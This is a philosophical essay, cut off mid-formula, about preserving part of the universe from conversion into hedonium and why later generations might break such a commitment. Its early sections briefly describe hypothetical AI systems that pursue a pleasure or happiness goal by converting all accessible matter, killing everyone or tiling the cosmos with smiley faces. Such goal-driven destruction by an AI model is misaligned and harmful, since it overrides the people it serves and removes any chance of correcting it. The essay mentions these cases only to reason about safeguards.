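# Protecting a reserve of matter and energy from later conversion into optimized experience

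## The proposal to leave part of the universe unconverted

Optimized experience, or hedonium, is matter arranged to produce as much valuable experience, usually pleasure, as its mass and energy allow. Nobody knows how to build it. Philosophers discuss it because a sufficiently advanced civilization might be able to rebuild planets, stars and eventually whole galaxies into it, and because some moral theories imply that it should. Conversion means this rebuilding and the use of energy to run the result. A reserve is the share of matter and energy that a civilization decides not to convert. Existing proposals for a reserve deal mostly with its size and location. They leave open how the decision could bind later generations, who may want the reserve for themselves and be able to take it.

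### What a civilization would build

The philosopher Nick Bostrom has described how a machine might convert matter into pleasure. Goodreads' *Superintelligence Quotes* lists the description as a passage from his book *Superintelligence*, and it also circulates online as Bostrom (2014), *Science AMA series*, a citation to a public question-and-answer session. An artificial intelligence whose only final goal is pleasure first turns matter into computronium, which is matter organized in the best way for computing, and uses it to run digital minds in a state of euphoria. It then reduces the computation each mind needs. It might simulate only the brain's reward circuitry and leave out memory, perception, planning and language. It might also model the brain coarsely, replace common computations with a lookup table of stored answers, or let many minds share most of their hardware. Each reduction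 yields more pleasure per kilogram of matter, provided that what remains still feels anything.

A hedonist might want to convert matter into hedonium everywhere because, under hedonistic utilitarianism, an act is right only if no other available act would produce a greater balance of pleasure over suffering. Place and species make no difference. A lifeless planet produces no pleasure, and an inhabited one probably produces far less than the same mass of hedonium would, so every kilogram left as it is counts as a loss. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, a paper on the moral claims of digital minds, gives a reason to expect a large gap, which is that mass-produced digital minds could draw vast collective benefits from relatively small amounts of resources. Humans compare badly on this measure. Baum and Owe (2022) point out in *Earth-Cosmos Binary* that evolution shaped the human body for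 reproduction, and it would be a coincidence if the result were also the best arrangement of matter by some moral standard.

The plan's savings depend on a theory of consciousness. Bostrom lets the machine use any shortcut that leaves pleasure intact "according to its definition of pleasure", and that definition could be wrong. A functionalist, who holds that a mind is a pattern of computation regardless of hardware, can accept the basic plan but doubt that the shortcuts preserve experience. Fetching a stored answer from a table might involve no experience, even if computing the answer afresh would. A thousand minds on shared hardware might be one mind counted a thousand times. Anyone who thinks that experience depends on living tissue, or on the physical structure of a brain, will expect the whole construction to feel nothing. If the theory were false, a rebuilt galaxy might run exactly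 as designed and contain no pleasure, and engineers could not easily detect the mistake because they would use the same theory to decide what to measure.

### Bostrom's preserve

The best-known proposal for a reserve appears in Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, in a discussion of what goals to give a superintelligent machine. One option is to have it work out what is objectively right and then do that. Bostrom worries that hedonistic utilitarianism might be correct, in which case the machine would convert the accessible universe into hedonium. Everyone would probably die, since simulating existing human brains is not the most efficient way to produce pleasure. As a compromise, he suggests that humanity could allow the conversion of almost everything but keep "a small preserve, say the Milky Way", where humans and other animals could live and develop for billions of years. A hundred billion galaxies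 would still be converted, which would be nearly as good "in fractional terms" as converting everything. *Superintelligence odds and ends II* (Haggstrom, 2014) reprints the passage at length.

If N galaxies are available and each would yield about the same amount of pleasure, leaving one unconverted reduces the hedonist's total by a fraction of 1/N. With a hundred billion galaxies, the hedonist still gets 99.999999999 per cent of the possible pleasure.

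That N is too high, because many of the galaxies astronomers can see are unreachable. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, calculates that the affectable universe, the region that anything leaving Earth today could ever influence, has a radius of 16.5 billion light years, against 46.4 billion for the observable universe. Less than 5 per cent of the galaxies now in view lie inside it. *A Map of the Universe* puts the number of reachable stars at about 2 × 10<sup>21</sup>. If the Milky Way has some 200 billion stars, reserving that many would deny the hedonist about one part in 10<sup>10</sup> of the total, ten times Bostrom's figure. The fraction would be larger if ships were slow. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, estimate that a civilization expanding at half the speed of light could gather only about a thirty-sixth of the mass it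 could gather at 99 per cent of the speed of light. Even at the slower speed, the Milky Way would be something like one part in a hundred million of what the civilization could reach.

The date matters more than the speed because space is expanding at an accelerating rate. Ord calculates that in about 150 billion years, this expansion will have cut off the Local Group, the 55 gravitationally bound galaxies that include our own, from everything else. His figures assume that the acceleration continues, which most cosmologists expect but have not settled. For a hedonist living here after that, the Milky Way will hold a large part of the matter available to convert. The fraction that makes the reserve look small therefore applies at the time of the bargain, when the other galaxies can still be reached.

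A strict hedonist, who cares only about the balance of pleasure, has no reason to accept the compromise, even if it gives up only one part in 10<sup>11</sup>. Bostrom concedes this. He writes that anyone who prefers the preserve lacks a "lexically dominant" preference for acting rightly, meaning one that no amount of anything else could outweigh, though he thinks they can still give morality great weight. Haggstrom doubts even this, arguing that pleasure in other galaxies does not make up for the pleasure the reserve forgoes in this one. The small size of the fraction is therefore most persuasive to people who already hold several values, or who are unsure which to hold.

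Baum and Owe credit Bostrom for the idea and develop it at length. Their Earth-Cosmos Binary would preserve Earth and some region around it for existing life and optimize the rest for some conception of moral value, which need not be pleasure. They leave open where the boundary runs, what to optimize beyond it, and what to do inside it. They find the case for the plan strong but cannot rule out the argument for optimizing everything. In *Publications*, Baum lists a journal version from April 2026 and calls it a "rough proposal". On HedWeb, David Pearce, a philosopher who writes about the abolition of suffering, sketches a much larger sanctuary, perhaps the Local Supercluster, which would hold existing sentient beings and be surrounded by hedonium.

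### What the reserve is for

People who agree on a reserve may want it for different reasons. Some want room to live by values other than those that govern conversion. Others want insurance in case the theory behind conversion is wrong. Others think nature has a claim to be left alone, whether or not anybody benefits. These reasons are compatible while the reserve is only a boundary on a map, but they conflict when applied to a particular place inside it, such as a star system with a Sun-like star, a lifeless rocky planet and a belt of asteroids.

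If the reserve exists to make room for other ways of living, settlers can move in. They can mine the belt, give the planet an atmosphere, and build whatever their religion or politics calls for. They may well be less happy than hedonium would be, which is acceptable because the purpose is to let them choose. Baum and Owe consider a more radical version of this idea, in which each moral faction gets its own region of the universe to optimize by its own standard. They think this might help people who cannot agree on a single plan avoid fighting over one.

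A reserve kept as insurance has to be used more sparingly, because the system must remain useful to people who discover a mistake. The mistake might be in how the conversion is carried out. Baum and Owe borrow the example of a machine that is told to maximize happiness and fills the cosmos with smiley faces. In that case the insurance is the living things in the reserve, which still have value whatever happened elsewhere, provided the failure did not also break down the boundary. The moral theory itself might also be false. Haggstrom raises the grim possibility that suffering outweighs pleasure in every sentient life and that we have evolved not to recognize this, in which case a hedonist machine would aim for a universe with no sentient beings. To insure against errors of theory, the reserve has to hold enough raw material for a second attempt on better principles. That allows some settlement,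 but not a growing economy that uses up the belt. Sandberg and colleagues note that such a hedge is most needed when a civilization must fix its plan before expanding and cannot renegotiate once the ships have left.

The most exact proposal for a large reserve in space comes from writers concerned with mining. Elvis and Milligan (2019), in *How much of the Solar System should we leave as Wilderness?*, would limit use to one-eighth of the exploitable material in the Solar System for as long as economic growth remains exponential. They chose one-eighth because use that keeps doubling would go from there to the whole in three doublings. At 3.5 per cent growth a year, each doubling takes about 20 years, so a civilization that reached one-eighth would have about 60 years left to change its economy. They call the other seven-eighths wilderness, but their stated reason for leaving it is to avoid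 running out of material, so in the terms used here it is an insurance policy.

Someone who wants nature left alone for its own sake would keep miners out permanently. What visitors could do depends on how wilderness is defined. Elvis and Milligan use a permissive definition from the US Wilderness Act of 1964, which allows study and visits so long as nobody stays. They quote an earlier set of rules for parks on Mars under which travellers would leave no waste, keep to fixed routes, and sterilize the outside of their suits. *Is the Solar System a Wilderness or a Construction Site?* (2025) describes a stricter conservationist school, which holds that people owe protection to the planet or moon itself, ideally from robots as well as crews. On this view, creating an atmosphere for settlers would be an act of destruction. Baum and Owe are sceptical. They find it almost unthinkable that turning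 Earth into another dead planet would be an improvement, and infer that bringing dead planets to life would generally be good.

The purposes also differ in what could justify ending the reserve. If scientists somehow settled the theory of consciousness in the hedonist's favour, the case for keeping the reserve as insurance would be weaker. The settlers would still want their homes, and the argument from the value of an untouched planet would be unaffected, because it doesn't depend on a theory of pleasure.

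### Leaving matter alone and storing it

Any large part of the universe would keep changing even if it were left unconverted. Baum and Owe observe that the cosmos is always changing and that preservation can at most keep it within some range. An untouched star keeps burning its fuel, and the light it emits is lost for good. A civilization that wants to use the energy later has to intervene, for instance by taking the star apart and storing the hydrogen cold, which also affects how well a reserve can be defended.

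How much energy is wasted by letting stars burn depends on a civilization's technology. Sandberg and colleagues estimate that a typical star radiates about 0.07 per cent of its mass over its life. This loss is trivial for a civilization that can turn mass directly into energy. But fusing hydrogen into helium releases only about 0.7 per cent of its mass, so a civilization limited to fusion would lose a tenth or more of the energy it could have obtained from the star. In addition, about 2.5 per cent of the mass that now goes into new stars ends up in black holes, and some gas escapes from galaxies. To prevent the black hole losses, Sandberg and colleagues consider seeding gas clouds with dust so that they break up before very heavy stars can form. Such intervention might be a good way to conserve stored energy, but it would be odd in a nature reserve.

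Sandberg and colleagues also gave a reason to think that stored energy would become more useful over time. Erasing one bit of information takes at least kT ln 2 of energy, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature of the surroundings that absorb the waste heat. The background radiation that fills space is now at about 3 kelvin. It will cool for some 1.4 trillion years and level off near 2.7 × 10<sup>−30</sup> kelvin. A joule used then could erase roughly 10<sup>30</sup> times as many bits as a joule used today, so a civilization that wants as much computation as possible, including hedonium, should save its fuel until then.

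Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, reply that waste heat can go into any body that has not yet reached equilibrium, not only into the background radiation. If such a body has entropy S and could hold at most S<sub>max</sub>, it can absorb the disorder from (S<sub>max</sub> − S)/ln 2 erased bits, with entropy measured in units of k. This works equally well now or in a trillion years. The gap between the two entropies, which physicists call negentropy, is the resource that runs out, and waiting does not enlarge it. Waiting helps only after a civilization has taken control of all the matter it can reach and run it down to a uniform temperature. Their model leaves out much of real cosmology, as they admit, but the objection looks sound, and it removes the promised factor of 10<sup>30</sup> for any civilization that still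 has stars to use. The ordinary case for storage still holds, since a star left to shine loses its negentropy by radiating into empty space. Bennett and colleagues add that one might hope to see a few stars and supernovae kept anyway, as "a grand public art project".

The founders of a reserve would have to decide whether to measure it by mass or by usable energy. A galaxy of burnt-out stars would meet a quota set in kilograms, but it would be of little use to settlers or to anyone hoping for a second attempt. A quota set in usable energy would require the guardians to extinguish the stars, because stars use up that energy as they shine.

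### Capture and conversion

Capture means taking control of the reserve, or of the body that guards it, in violation of the terms on which it was set up. Suppose a faction takes over the guardians of the Milky Way, closes most of it to newcomers and charges the existing settlers rent. People may suffer under the faction for a very long time, but the planets and most of the fuel would remain, and a later government could restore the old rules. Capture does some permanent harm if the faction kills people or depletes the stores, though most of the reserve can survive it.

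Conversion is much harder to undo. Baum and Owe imagine a civilization that discovers better methods of optimization partway through its expansion and could go back to rebuild the regions it converted first. It could not recover the energy already spent, or the species, cities and landscapes that stood there before. If the theory of consciousness that guided the conversion was right, the converted matter is full of minds, and reclaiming it would mean killing them. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* warns that such minds could have superhumanly strong claims to resources. If the theory was false, the hardware contains no minds, but people who wanted to clear it away would need to be very sure of that, on a question their predecessors got wrong.

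Capture endangers the reserve mainly because it can lead to conversion, and the danger is greater when conversion can follow quickly. Others would have plenty of time to intervene if the captor first had to spend a million years dismantling stars, but almost none if the captor controlled machines that were already in place and only had to lift a prohibition.

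## Why later people might want the reserve

Later people might want the reserve because they have become sure of the theory behind conversion. Imagine that, ten thousand years after the founding, a faction holds that hedonium works as its designers intended and that pleasure is all that matters. Its argument for opening the reserve has four premises:

1. A unit of matter or energy yields far more value converted than unconverted.
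2. Value adds up without diminishing, so the hedonium already built elsewhere does not weaken the case for building more.
3. Waiting wastes resources.
4. People now know enough to act.

If all four are true, the reserve is insurance against a mistake that nobody made, and its price is an enormous amount of happiness.

### The gain from conversion

Shulman (2012), in *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?*, points out that life on Earth produces pleasure and pain at a very low density compared with what technology might allow. The Sun gives off many orders of magnitude more energy than all living things use, and Earth intercepts less than one part in two billion of its light. But settlers in the reserve could close much of this gap by collecting the wasted light and using it to run ordinary, varied digital lives. The faction favoring conversion therefore has to show that hedonium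 would beat even an efficient settlement by a wide margin.

Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia*, an essay on how hard a near-ideal future would be to reach, supports the faction on this point. It argues that value per unit of resources is probably fat-tailed, meaning the very best uses are many times better than almost all the others. In one survey it cites, more than half of respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense. This is weak evidence, because the respondents were comparing memories and all had human brains. More generally, the essay argues that matter can be arranged in an astronomical number of ways, so it would be surprising if the best arrangement were only slightly better than a typical one.

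A fat tail also makes conversion easier to get wrong. Forethought illustrates this with a model in which the value of a future is the product of several independent factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity, each drawn at random between 0 and 1. With five factors, the average product is about 0.03, and the best outcome in a thousand scores about 0.48. If one factor is close to zero, the product is too, however high the others are. The more the best arrangement is worth compared with similar ones, the more precisely the engineers have to produce it, so a faction that claims a larger gain also needs a more exact theory.

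Knutsson (2017) doubts that the gain is a quantity. He asks whether one could produce more units of fear or more units of pride per joule, and says nobody could answer without first knowing what the units are. One candidate for a unit of pleasure is the smallest difference a subject can notice. By that measure, hardware built to maximize such differences could score very high without feeling anything we would recognize as great pleasure. The faction can reply that it doesn't need exact units. If a converted star supported a trillion complete minds, each plainly happier than any settler, most people would agree that it contained more pleasure. This reply works for complete minds, but the largest savings come from Bostrom's shortcuts, which remove most of the mind and so make the comparison unclear again.

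### A small share and a huge amount

Bostrom's preserve seems to sacrifice little because the Milky Way is a small share of what a civilization could reach. Forethought counts 20 billion galaxies in the affectable universe, so if value adds up without diminishing, leaving one galaxy unconverted loses a twenty-billionth of the value of the best possible future. But if value adds up this way, each parcel of matter also counts independently of the rest, which supports Haggstrom's objection that pleasure in other galaxies cannot make up for what we lose by keeping the reserve.

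The reserve is vast in absolute terms. Haggstrom supposes that the preserved galaxy might hold 10<sup>24</sup> thriving beings but could instead hold 10<sup>45</sup> even happier ones. He compares dismissing that difference as a small fraction of the total to excusing a murder because more than seven billion other people are still alive. Bostrom himself has written that at least 10<sup>58</sup> human lives are at stake in the future. A twenty-billionth of that is 5 × 10<sup>47</sup> lives. Sotala and Gloor, in *Superintelligent AI and Suffering Risks*, cite an estimate that one star could support 10<sup>25</sup> minds, so even a campaign to open a single star system would have a great deal to offer.

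The faction can also use the argument about small fractions against the reserve. If the hedonist should not miss one galaxy in 20 billion, the settlers should not miss one of their galaxy's 200 billion stars. The same argument applies to each star after that, until few are left.

The case for conversion weakens if each additional similar experience adds less value. MacAskill (2026), in *The Saturation View*, proposes that the worth of an experience depends on how good it feels and on how many similar experiences already exist. He pictures all possible experiences as a colour wheel lit by lamps. Each experience sends current to the lamps at its own spot and nearby, and each extra unit of current adds less light than the one before. After 20 billion galaxies of nearly identical bliss, that spot is about as bright as it can get, so another such galaxy would add almost no value. Settlers who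 lived in many different ways would light other parts of the wheel. MacAskill's most persuasive argument is that most people, given an extremely long life, would choose a variety of wonderful experiences over endless repetition of the best, even if they were guaranteed never to be bored.

The faction's best reply is to vary the hedonium. On MacAskill's default assumptions, each experience covers only a tiny part of the range of possible experiences, and value stays roughly proportional to quantity until there are many very similar experiences. A planner could therefore fill the Milky Way with kinds of bliss that exist nowhere else and get nearly the full gain. This would answer the complaint about monotony, but the settlers would still have nowhere to live.

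Critics also reject the view outright. It makes the worth of a life here depend on lives in galaxies that nobody here will ever visit. MacAskill accepts that this is unavoidable for anyone who values variety in itself. *The reified referent*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that a change cannot make the world better if no individual gains from it. MacAskill acknowledges that his draft got a lot of pushback.

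There may also be a ceiling on how much good a civilization can add to the universe. Once 20 billion galaxies of hedonium had brought it close to the ceiling, the Milky Way's pleasure would hardly matter, but its suffering might still matter a great deal. Forethought considers a ceiling low enough for one very good solar system to get halfway to it, with a matching floor for bad things, which are counted separately. One star system's worth of bad things would then be enough to erase half the value that a civilization filling every reachable star could achieve. A reserve with disease, predators and unhappy settlers would be an obvious source of them. People who held this view would want to close the reserve to end its suffering, even though they would not need more hedonium.

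### Acting on a one-in-a-thousand chance

The faction might argue that it knows enough to act even if the theory is probably false. Suppose that the present use of the reserve is worth 1 unit, and that conversion is worth 1,000 units if the theory is true and nothing if it is false. Conversion then has the higher expected value for anyone who gives the theory more than a 0.1 per cent chance of being true. Someone who gives it a 1 per cent chance would expect conversion to do ten times as much good as leaving the reserve alone.

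The result changes quickly if a failed conversion could be worse than nothing. If failure produces suffering worth −L, conversion is the better bet only when p is greater than (1 + L)/(1,000 + L). For L = 100 the threshold is about 9 per cent, and for L = 1,000 it is just over 50 per cent. Shulman assumes by default that hardware built for pain could yield as much of it per joule as the best hardware could yield pleasure, which would make the worst case about as bad as the best case is good. A botched attempt at hedonium would probably fall well short of that, since nobody would have optimized it for pain, but Knutsson notes that pain-producing hardware might be cheaper or easier to build. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to the evolutionary asymmetry objection* questions whether the best possible pleasure is as intense as the worst possible suffering. L is unknown, but even a small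 chance of a large L would move the threshold well above 0.1 per cent.

The simple sum also ignores option value, which is the benefit of keeping a choice open until more is known. Conversion is irreversible, whereas people who wait can still convert later. Suppose that research would settle whether the theory is true, and that the delay would cost a fraction c of what conversion could achieve. Waiting is then better if

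c < (1 − p)/(1,000p).

At p = 50 per cent, the faction should accept any delay that wastes less than 0.1 per cent of the resources. A Sun-like star shines for about 10 billion years, so it takes roughly 10 million years to burn 0.1 per cent of the fuel it will ever burn. Even a faction that was 99 per cent sure should wait up to about 100,000 years for a conclusive answer, and longer if the guardians had stored the fuel cold. Waiting wastes resources, as the faction claims, but very slowly. The case for delay becomes much stronger if research might find another use of the matter that is also worth 1,000 units. A faction that was 50 per cent sure should then give up as much as half the resources to learn which use was right.

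These figures are based on the assumption that an answer will come. The faction can reply that outside tests may never show whether hedonium feels anything, in which case each generation would wait for evidence that never arrives. It can add that keeping the reserve is also risky, because the loss would be enormous if the theory is true. This is a serious reply to anyone who demands certainty, but it is weaker against people who can name a particular experiment and say how long it would take.

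People can support hedonium without wanting to build it soon. Qualia Computing's *Utilitronium Shockwaves vs. Gradients of Bliss* defends rebuilding matter for pure bliss, yet advises strict classical utilitarians to work "for the foreseeable future" towards minds that are very happy but still respond to information. Because this advice is temporary, a generation with working hedonium could accept all of it and conclude that the time for restraint had passed.

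The numbers in the example also depend on putting rival moral theories on a common scale. Forethought gives equal credence to three views and compares a good society confined to our solar system with the best feasible future, which scores 1 on each view. The good society scores 0.0001 on the view without limits and 0.8 on the other two. The average is a little over 0.5, so a guarantee of that society is worth about as much as a gamble with equal chances of the best future and extinction. This result assumes that the difference in value between extinction and the best future is the same on all three views. When the essay compares a safe plan with an ambitious one, matching the scales in other ways reverses their ranking. The faction's figure of 1,000 rests on a similar unstated choice, because someone who prizes untouched planets has no reason to value them at 1 unit of pleasure.

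A final doubt is that the larger the promised gain, the smaller the credence needed to justify conversion. With Haggstrom's populations the gain is about 10<sup>21</sup>, so a credence of one in 10<sup>21</sup> would be enough. Philosophers use the term "fanaticism" for this willingness to trade a certain good for a tiny chance of a vast one, and many regard it as a sign that the reasoning has gone wrong. If value has an upper limit V<sub>max</sub>, the problem disappears, because a gamble with a probability p of success can never be worth more than p × V<sub>max</sub>.

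MacAskill sets out the faction's strongest defence before answering it. A 99.9 per cent chance of ten times as much welfare seems better than a guarantee of the original amount. If so, another tenfold increase at the same odds should be better still. After 50,000 such steps the chance of getting anything is about 2 in 10<sup>22</sup>, and it is hard to say at which step to stop. MacAskill would stop when more welfare could only come from near-copies of experiences that already exist in abundance. A total hedonist has no such stopping point. But 0.1 per cent is not a minute probability in this sense, since people insure their houses against less likely events. The doubt applies mainly to a faction that uses an astronomical gain to make up for very poor evidence.

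### New values and new rulers

A population can come to favour conversion without hearing a good argument for it. MacAskill's essay *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025) describes how values have changed as people died and their children only partly inherited them, and how future technology might alter that process. Support for a reserve would be subject to the same turnover. In Scientific American's *How Wild Should We Let the Solar System Be?*, Milligan said he would be surprised if people a century or two from now lived by rationales that make sense today, though he added that many great human projects have taken several generations.

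Technology could end this drift or accelerate it. MacAskill expects that most future beings will be artificial and that their makers will choose those beings' preferences. Founders could use this power to give their successors a lasting attachment to the reserve. Later designers who favoured conversion could instead create a population that unanimously agreed with them, without persuading anyone who already existed.

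Self-modification would let people do the same to themselves. MacAskill's example is a zealot who chooses to become so certain of a religion that no new evidence could change the belief. People might also keep a preference because part of what they want is to go on having it. If members of the confident faction fixed their belief in hedonism in this way, their later confidence would be no evidence that hedonism was true. An observer would have to find out how they came to believe it. Guardian systems might also drift, for different, technical reasons. How a changed view arose is a separate question from whether it should prevail.

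Other people might want the reserve without caring about pleasure or morality. A ruler could use its matter and energy to build weapons, gain computing power or live longer. MacAskill thinks dictators are more likely than most people to be sadistic, narcissistic, manipulative or psychopathic. Indefinite lifespans would give them more to gain from keeping power. They would not need permanent control at the outset, because a government secure for ten years could use that time to secure itself for another twenty, and then use those twenty to secure forty more. MacAskill calls this lock-in escape velocity. Similarly, a faction that held a few of the reserve's star systems could use their output to take the rest.

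Fear could also lead well-meaning people to seize the reserve. Anyone who expects a worse group to take it has a reason to take it first, even if they would prefer to leave it alone. That reason is stronger when the reserve is larger, because more fuel would make an enemy more dangerous.

### Growth

If the economy keeps growing, people will eventually want the reserve's material even if nobody's values change. Elvis and Milligan designed their one-eighth principle, the limit on mining in the Solar System, with such growth in mind. They estimate that an eighth of the iron in the asteroid belt is more than a million times Earth's known iron reserves. Elvis told Scientific American that he had hoped this supply would last something like 10,000 years, but his calculation gave 400. Iron use has grown by roughly 3.5 per cent a year since the Industrial Revolution. At that rate, demand doubles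 about every 20 years and grows about a millionfold in 400 years.

After that, the remaining seven-eighths would last only about 60 years, or three more doublings. New sources would add little time. The Kuiper Belt, a ring of icy bodies beyond Neptune, may hold ten times as much material as the asteroid belt, enough for about another 60 years. The far more distant Oort cloud of comets would add about 80 more.

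Long-range forecasts of this kind have a poor record. Scientific American cites an 1894 prediction that horse manure would bury London's streets nine feet deep within about fifty years. An economy can also produce more value without using more iron. Elvis and Milligan accept that recycling would lengthen the timescale, and they would drop the limit if people found a reliable way to stop growth when they chose. They doubt that recycling could go on forever, partly because much of the metal would end up in space habitats whose residents would object to melting them down.

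Expansion to other stars would not solve the problem. If ships travel at a constant speed, the volume they can reach grows with the cube of time, so after t years it is growing by a fraction of about 3/t a year, which is only 0.3 per cent after 1,000 years. Vinding reports in *The future of growth* that energy use growing at 2.3 per cent a year would need the output of every star in the galaxy within 2,500 years, although light takes 100,000 years to cross it. An economy that kept growing exponentially would therefore need more than expansion could supply, and its members would start looking for unused matter closer to home.

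The size of the reserve affects how much warning later people get of a shortage. Elvis and Milligan's seven-eighths reserve would give them 60 years, but a reserve of one galaxy in 20 billion would give them almost none. If a civilization were already using all the other galaxies and its demand grew by 3.5 per cent a year, demand would increase by the equivalent of the Milky Way in about a twentieth of a second. Opening such a small reserve would not usefully postpone the shortage, although people close to it might still want what it contains.

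Elvis and Milligan want the limit in place centuries before anyone approaches it, because they expect restrictions to be much harder to introduce once companies and other interests depend on the material and compete for what is left. Mark Lupisella, a NASA engineer who has worked on protecting other worlds, told Scientific American that nobody is yet in a good position to make such specific claims about so much material over so long a period. Both points seem right. People can agree on a limit most easily before anyone has a stake in what it protects, but that is also when they know least about how much they will need. Elvis and Milligan try to allow for this by making the limit flexible, so that heavier use in one place requires more restraint in another. The same flexibility would give people a procedure for requesting a particular part of the reserve if they later wanted it.

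## What makes a commitment credible

The founders of a reserve could promise that nobody would ever convert it, but later people would need a reason to keep the promise. A commitment is credible when others can expect people to keep it because breaking it later will be unattractive or impossible. Economists and political scientists have studied such commitments mainly in cases of debt, war and inflation, where a government that cannot bind itself to a promise often ends up worse off.

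### Binding oneself and binding others

The economist Thomas Schelling wrote about people who gain by removing some of their own options. An army that burns the bridge behind it can no longer retreat, so its enemy has to expect a fight. *Parchment and Politics* (Levinson 2011), a law review article on why constitutions work, mentions people doing this in private life by placing an alarm clock out of reach or making friends pledge not to lend them cigarettes. The usual example is Ulysses, who had himself tied to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens' song without giving in to it.

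Ulysses restrained only himself, whereas the founders of a reserve want to restrain people who have not been born. Levinson notes that when a community seems to be restraining itself, one group may be extending its power over another, and that the two are hard to tell apart. Ulysses could also rely on his crew because he had stopped their ears with wax, but the reserve's later guardians will belong to the same civilization as the people who want to convert it and will hear the same arguments.

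### Time inconsistency

People may break a promise even if their values never change. Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, call a policy consistent if the decision at each date is the best one available then, given what has already happened and that later decisions will follow the same principle. They show that a consistent policy can produce worse results than a fixed rule, even when everybody agrees on the goal. In one of their examples, a government would prefer that nobody build houses on a flood plain. Once the houses are there, its best choice is to protect them with dams and levees. People build the houses because they foresee this.

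Guardians who released parts of the reserve only to save lives would have the same problem. Suppose a company just outside the boundary runs a trillion digital minds and will exhaust its fuel in a thousand years. The guardians would have preferred that the company never create minds it could not support, but letting the minds die seems worse than giving up one star. The company's managers created the minds expecting the guardians to give up the star. If other companies do the same, the guardians could lose the reserve through a series of humane choices.

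Kydland and Prescott express the problem with two periods. Let π<sub>1</sub> and π<sub>2</sub> be the government's policies, let x<sub>1</sub> and x<sub>2</sub> be what everyone else does, and let S measure how well society fares. People choose x<sub>1</sub> partly by guessing π<sub>2</sub>. A policymaker who waits until the second period takes x<sub>1</sub> as fixed and chooses π<sub>2</sub> so that

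(∂S/∂x<sub>2</sub>)(∂x<sub>2</sub>/∂π<sub>2</sub>) + ∂S/∂π<sub>2</sub> = 0.

One who could commit in advance would add another term to the left-hand side:

(∂x<sub>1</sub>/∂π<sub>2</sub>)[∂S/∂x<sub>1</sub> + (∂S/∂x<sub>2</sub>)(∂x<sub>2</sub>/∂x<sub>1</sub>)].

This term measures how the expected policy affects earlier behaviour. In the reserve example, it represents the minds that the company would not have created if it had expected a refusal. By the time the guardians decide, the minds exist, so the guardians have no reason to count this term. Kydland and Prescott stress that policymakers need not be "stupid or evil" for this to happen, and they need not be short-sighted either. A rule against rescues would solve the problem only if the company believed that the guardians would let a trillion minds die.

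### What stopped the English kings

*Constitutions and Commitment* (North and Weingast, 1989) studies a government that could decide not to repay its debts. They say a ruler can become trustworthy either by building a reputation for keeping promises or by accepting constraints that leave no room to break them. Reputation did little to restrain the Stuart kings of seventeenth-century England. In 1617 James I borrowed nearly £100,000 for one year, but the lenders did not get it back until 1628. In 1640 the government of Charles I seized £130,000 of bullion that merchants had put in the Tower of London for safekeeping.

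A good reputation is valuable only to a ruler who expects to need it. North and Weingast point out that a king who might lose his throne in a war cares little about borrowing in later decades. A ruler may also find someone else to borrow from. Edward I confiscated the wealth of England's Jews once Italian merchants had begun to operate on a larger scale. Guardians who protected the reserve only for their reputation might use its fuel if they were losing a war, or if they no longer needed the trust of anyone who cared about the reserve.

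After the Glorious Revolution of 1688, the king needed Parliament's consent to change the terms of a loan and could no longer dismiss judges at will. Government debt rose from about £1 million to nearly £17 million in nine years. The interest rate on the government's long-term loans fell from 14 per cent in the early 1690s to 3 per cent in the 1730s. Lenders would hardly have lent so much more at falling rates unless they had become more confident of repayment. North and Weingast concede that economic conditions also mattered but doubt that they explain so sudden a change. Levinson cites later work by David Stasavage, who found that the government's credibility depended on the preferences of members of Parliament and the coalitions they formed.

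The political scientist Kenneth Shepsle calls a commitment motivational if people keep it because they still want to, and imperative if they keep it because they cannot do otherwise. After 1688 the king's commitment to his lenders was largely imperative, since he could not change the terms alone. Parliament's was motivational, because it represented people with wealth to protect. The king was therefore bound only as long as Parliament wanted to bind him. An imperative commitment enforced by people depends on somebody's motives, and the founders of a reserve would have to ask why those motives should last. A physical obstacle, such as a long journey that delays an invading fleet, works regardless of what anyone wants.

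### Why the powerful obey a written rule

Levinson asks why a popular president or a large majority would obey a constitution that stands in the way. The philosopher Thomas Hobbes thought that a sovereign who could repeal any law was not bound by it. James Madison, one of the main designers of the US Constitution, feared that written rights would be mere "parchment barriers" against a determined majority. Lawyers often reply that courts will enforce the rules, but this doesn't explain why people with armies listen to judges. In 1801 the outgoing Federalist Party tried to hold on to power through the judiciary, but the new Republican majority in Congress repealed the Federalists' judiciary act, began impeaching their judges and intimidated the Supreme Court.

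A commitment needs guardians who go on wanting what the founders wanted, and a reason why opponents cannot simply remove those guardians. Levinson finds several such reasons in the work of social scientists. Rival groups may obey an arrangement they dislike because fighting over a new one would be worse for them, or because they expect to need each other's cooperation later. Parties and interest groups put effort into learning to work within the existing system, and would lose the benefit of that effort if the system changed. Some policies also increase their own support. When a town bans smoking in public places, smokers may quit or move away, so a larger share of the remaining residents supports the ban.

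This last effect might not help a reserve. Support inside the reserve would grow, because settlers would have homes to defend and people who preferred hedonium would tend to leave. But those who left would join the population outside, which would control nearly all the matter and energy. Unlike the town's smokers, the reserve's opponents might return with an army. Founders would therefore want people outside to have a stake in the reserve too.

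One way to give the hedonists a stake in the reserve is to make it part of a larger settlement. Levinson suggests that political institutions may last longer than particular policies because each institution produces many decisions, and nobody can predict who will gain from all of them. A reserve is a particular policy, and the hedonists know exactly how much matter and energy it denies them. If the treaty that protected it also settled everybody's borders, they could not attack the reserve without putting their own territory at risk. But a dispute over an unrelated border could then end the treaty, and the reserve would lose its protection.

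These explanations appeal mostly to interests or habits. Chafetz, a law professor responding to Levinson, argues that people also keep constitutional commitments because they feel morally obliged to. That sense of obligation could help protect a reserve as long as later people respected the founders' decision, but it would be least reliable against a faction that considered conversion a moral duty.

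### When a faction would try

Money and Banking's *Time Consistency*, a primer on economic policy, recommends institutions that make it costly for later policymakers to break a promise. Costs are less effective against people who expect to gain an enormous amount. Suppose that a faction gains G if it takes the reserve, loses C if it tries and fails, and gets nothing if it leaves the reserve alone. If its chance of success is s, it should try when

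sG > (1 − s)C,

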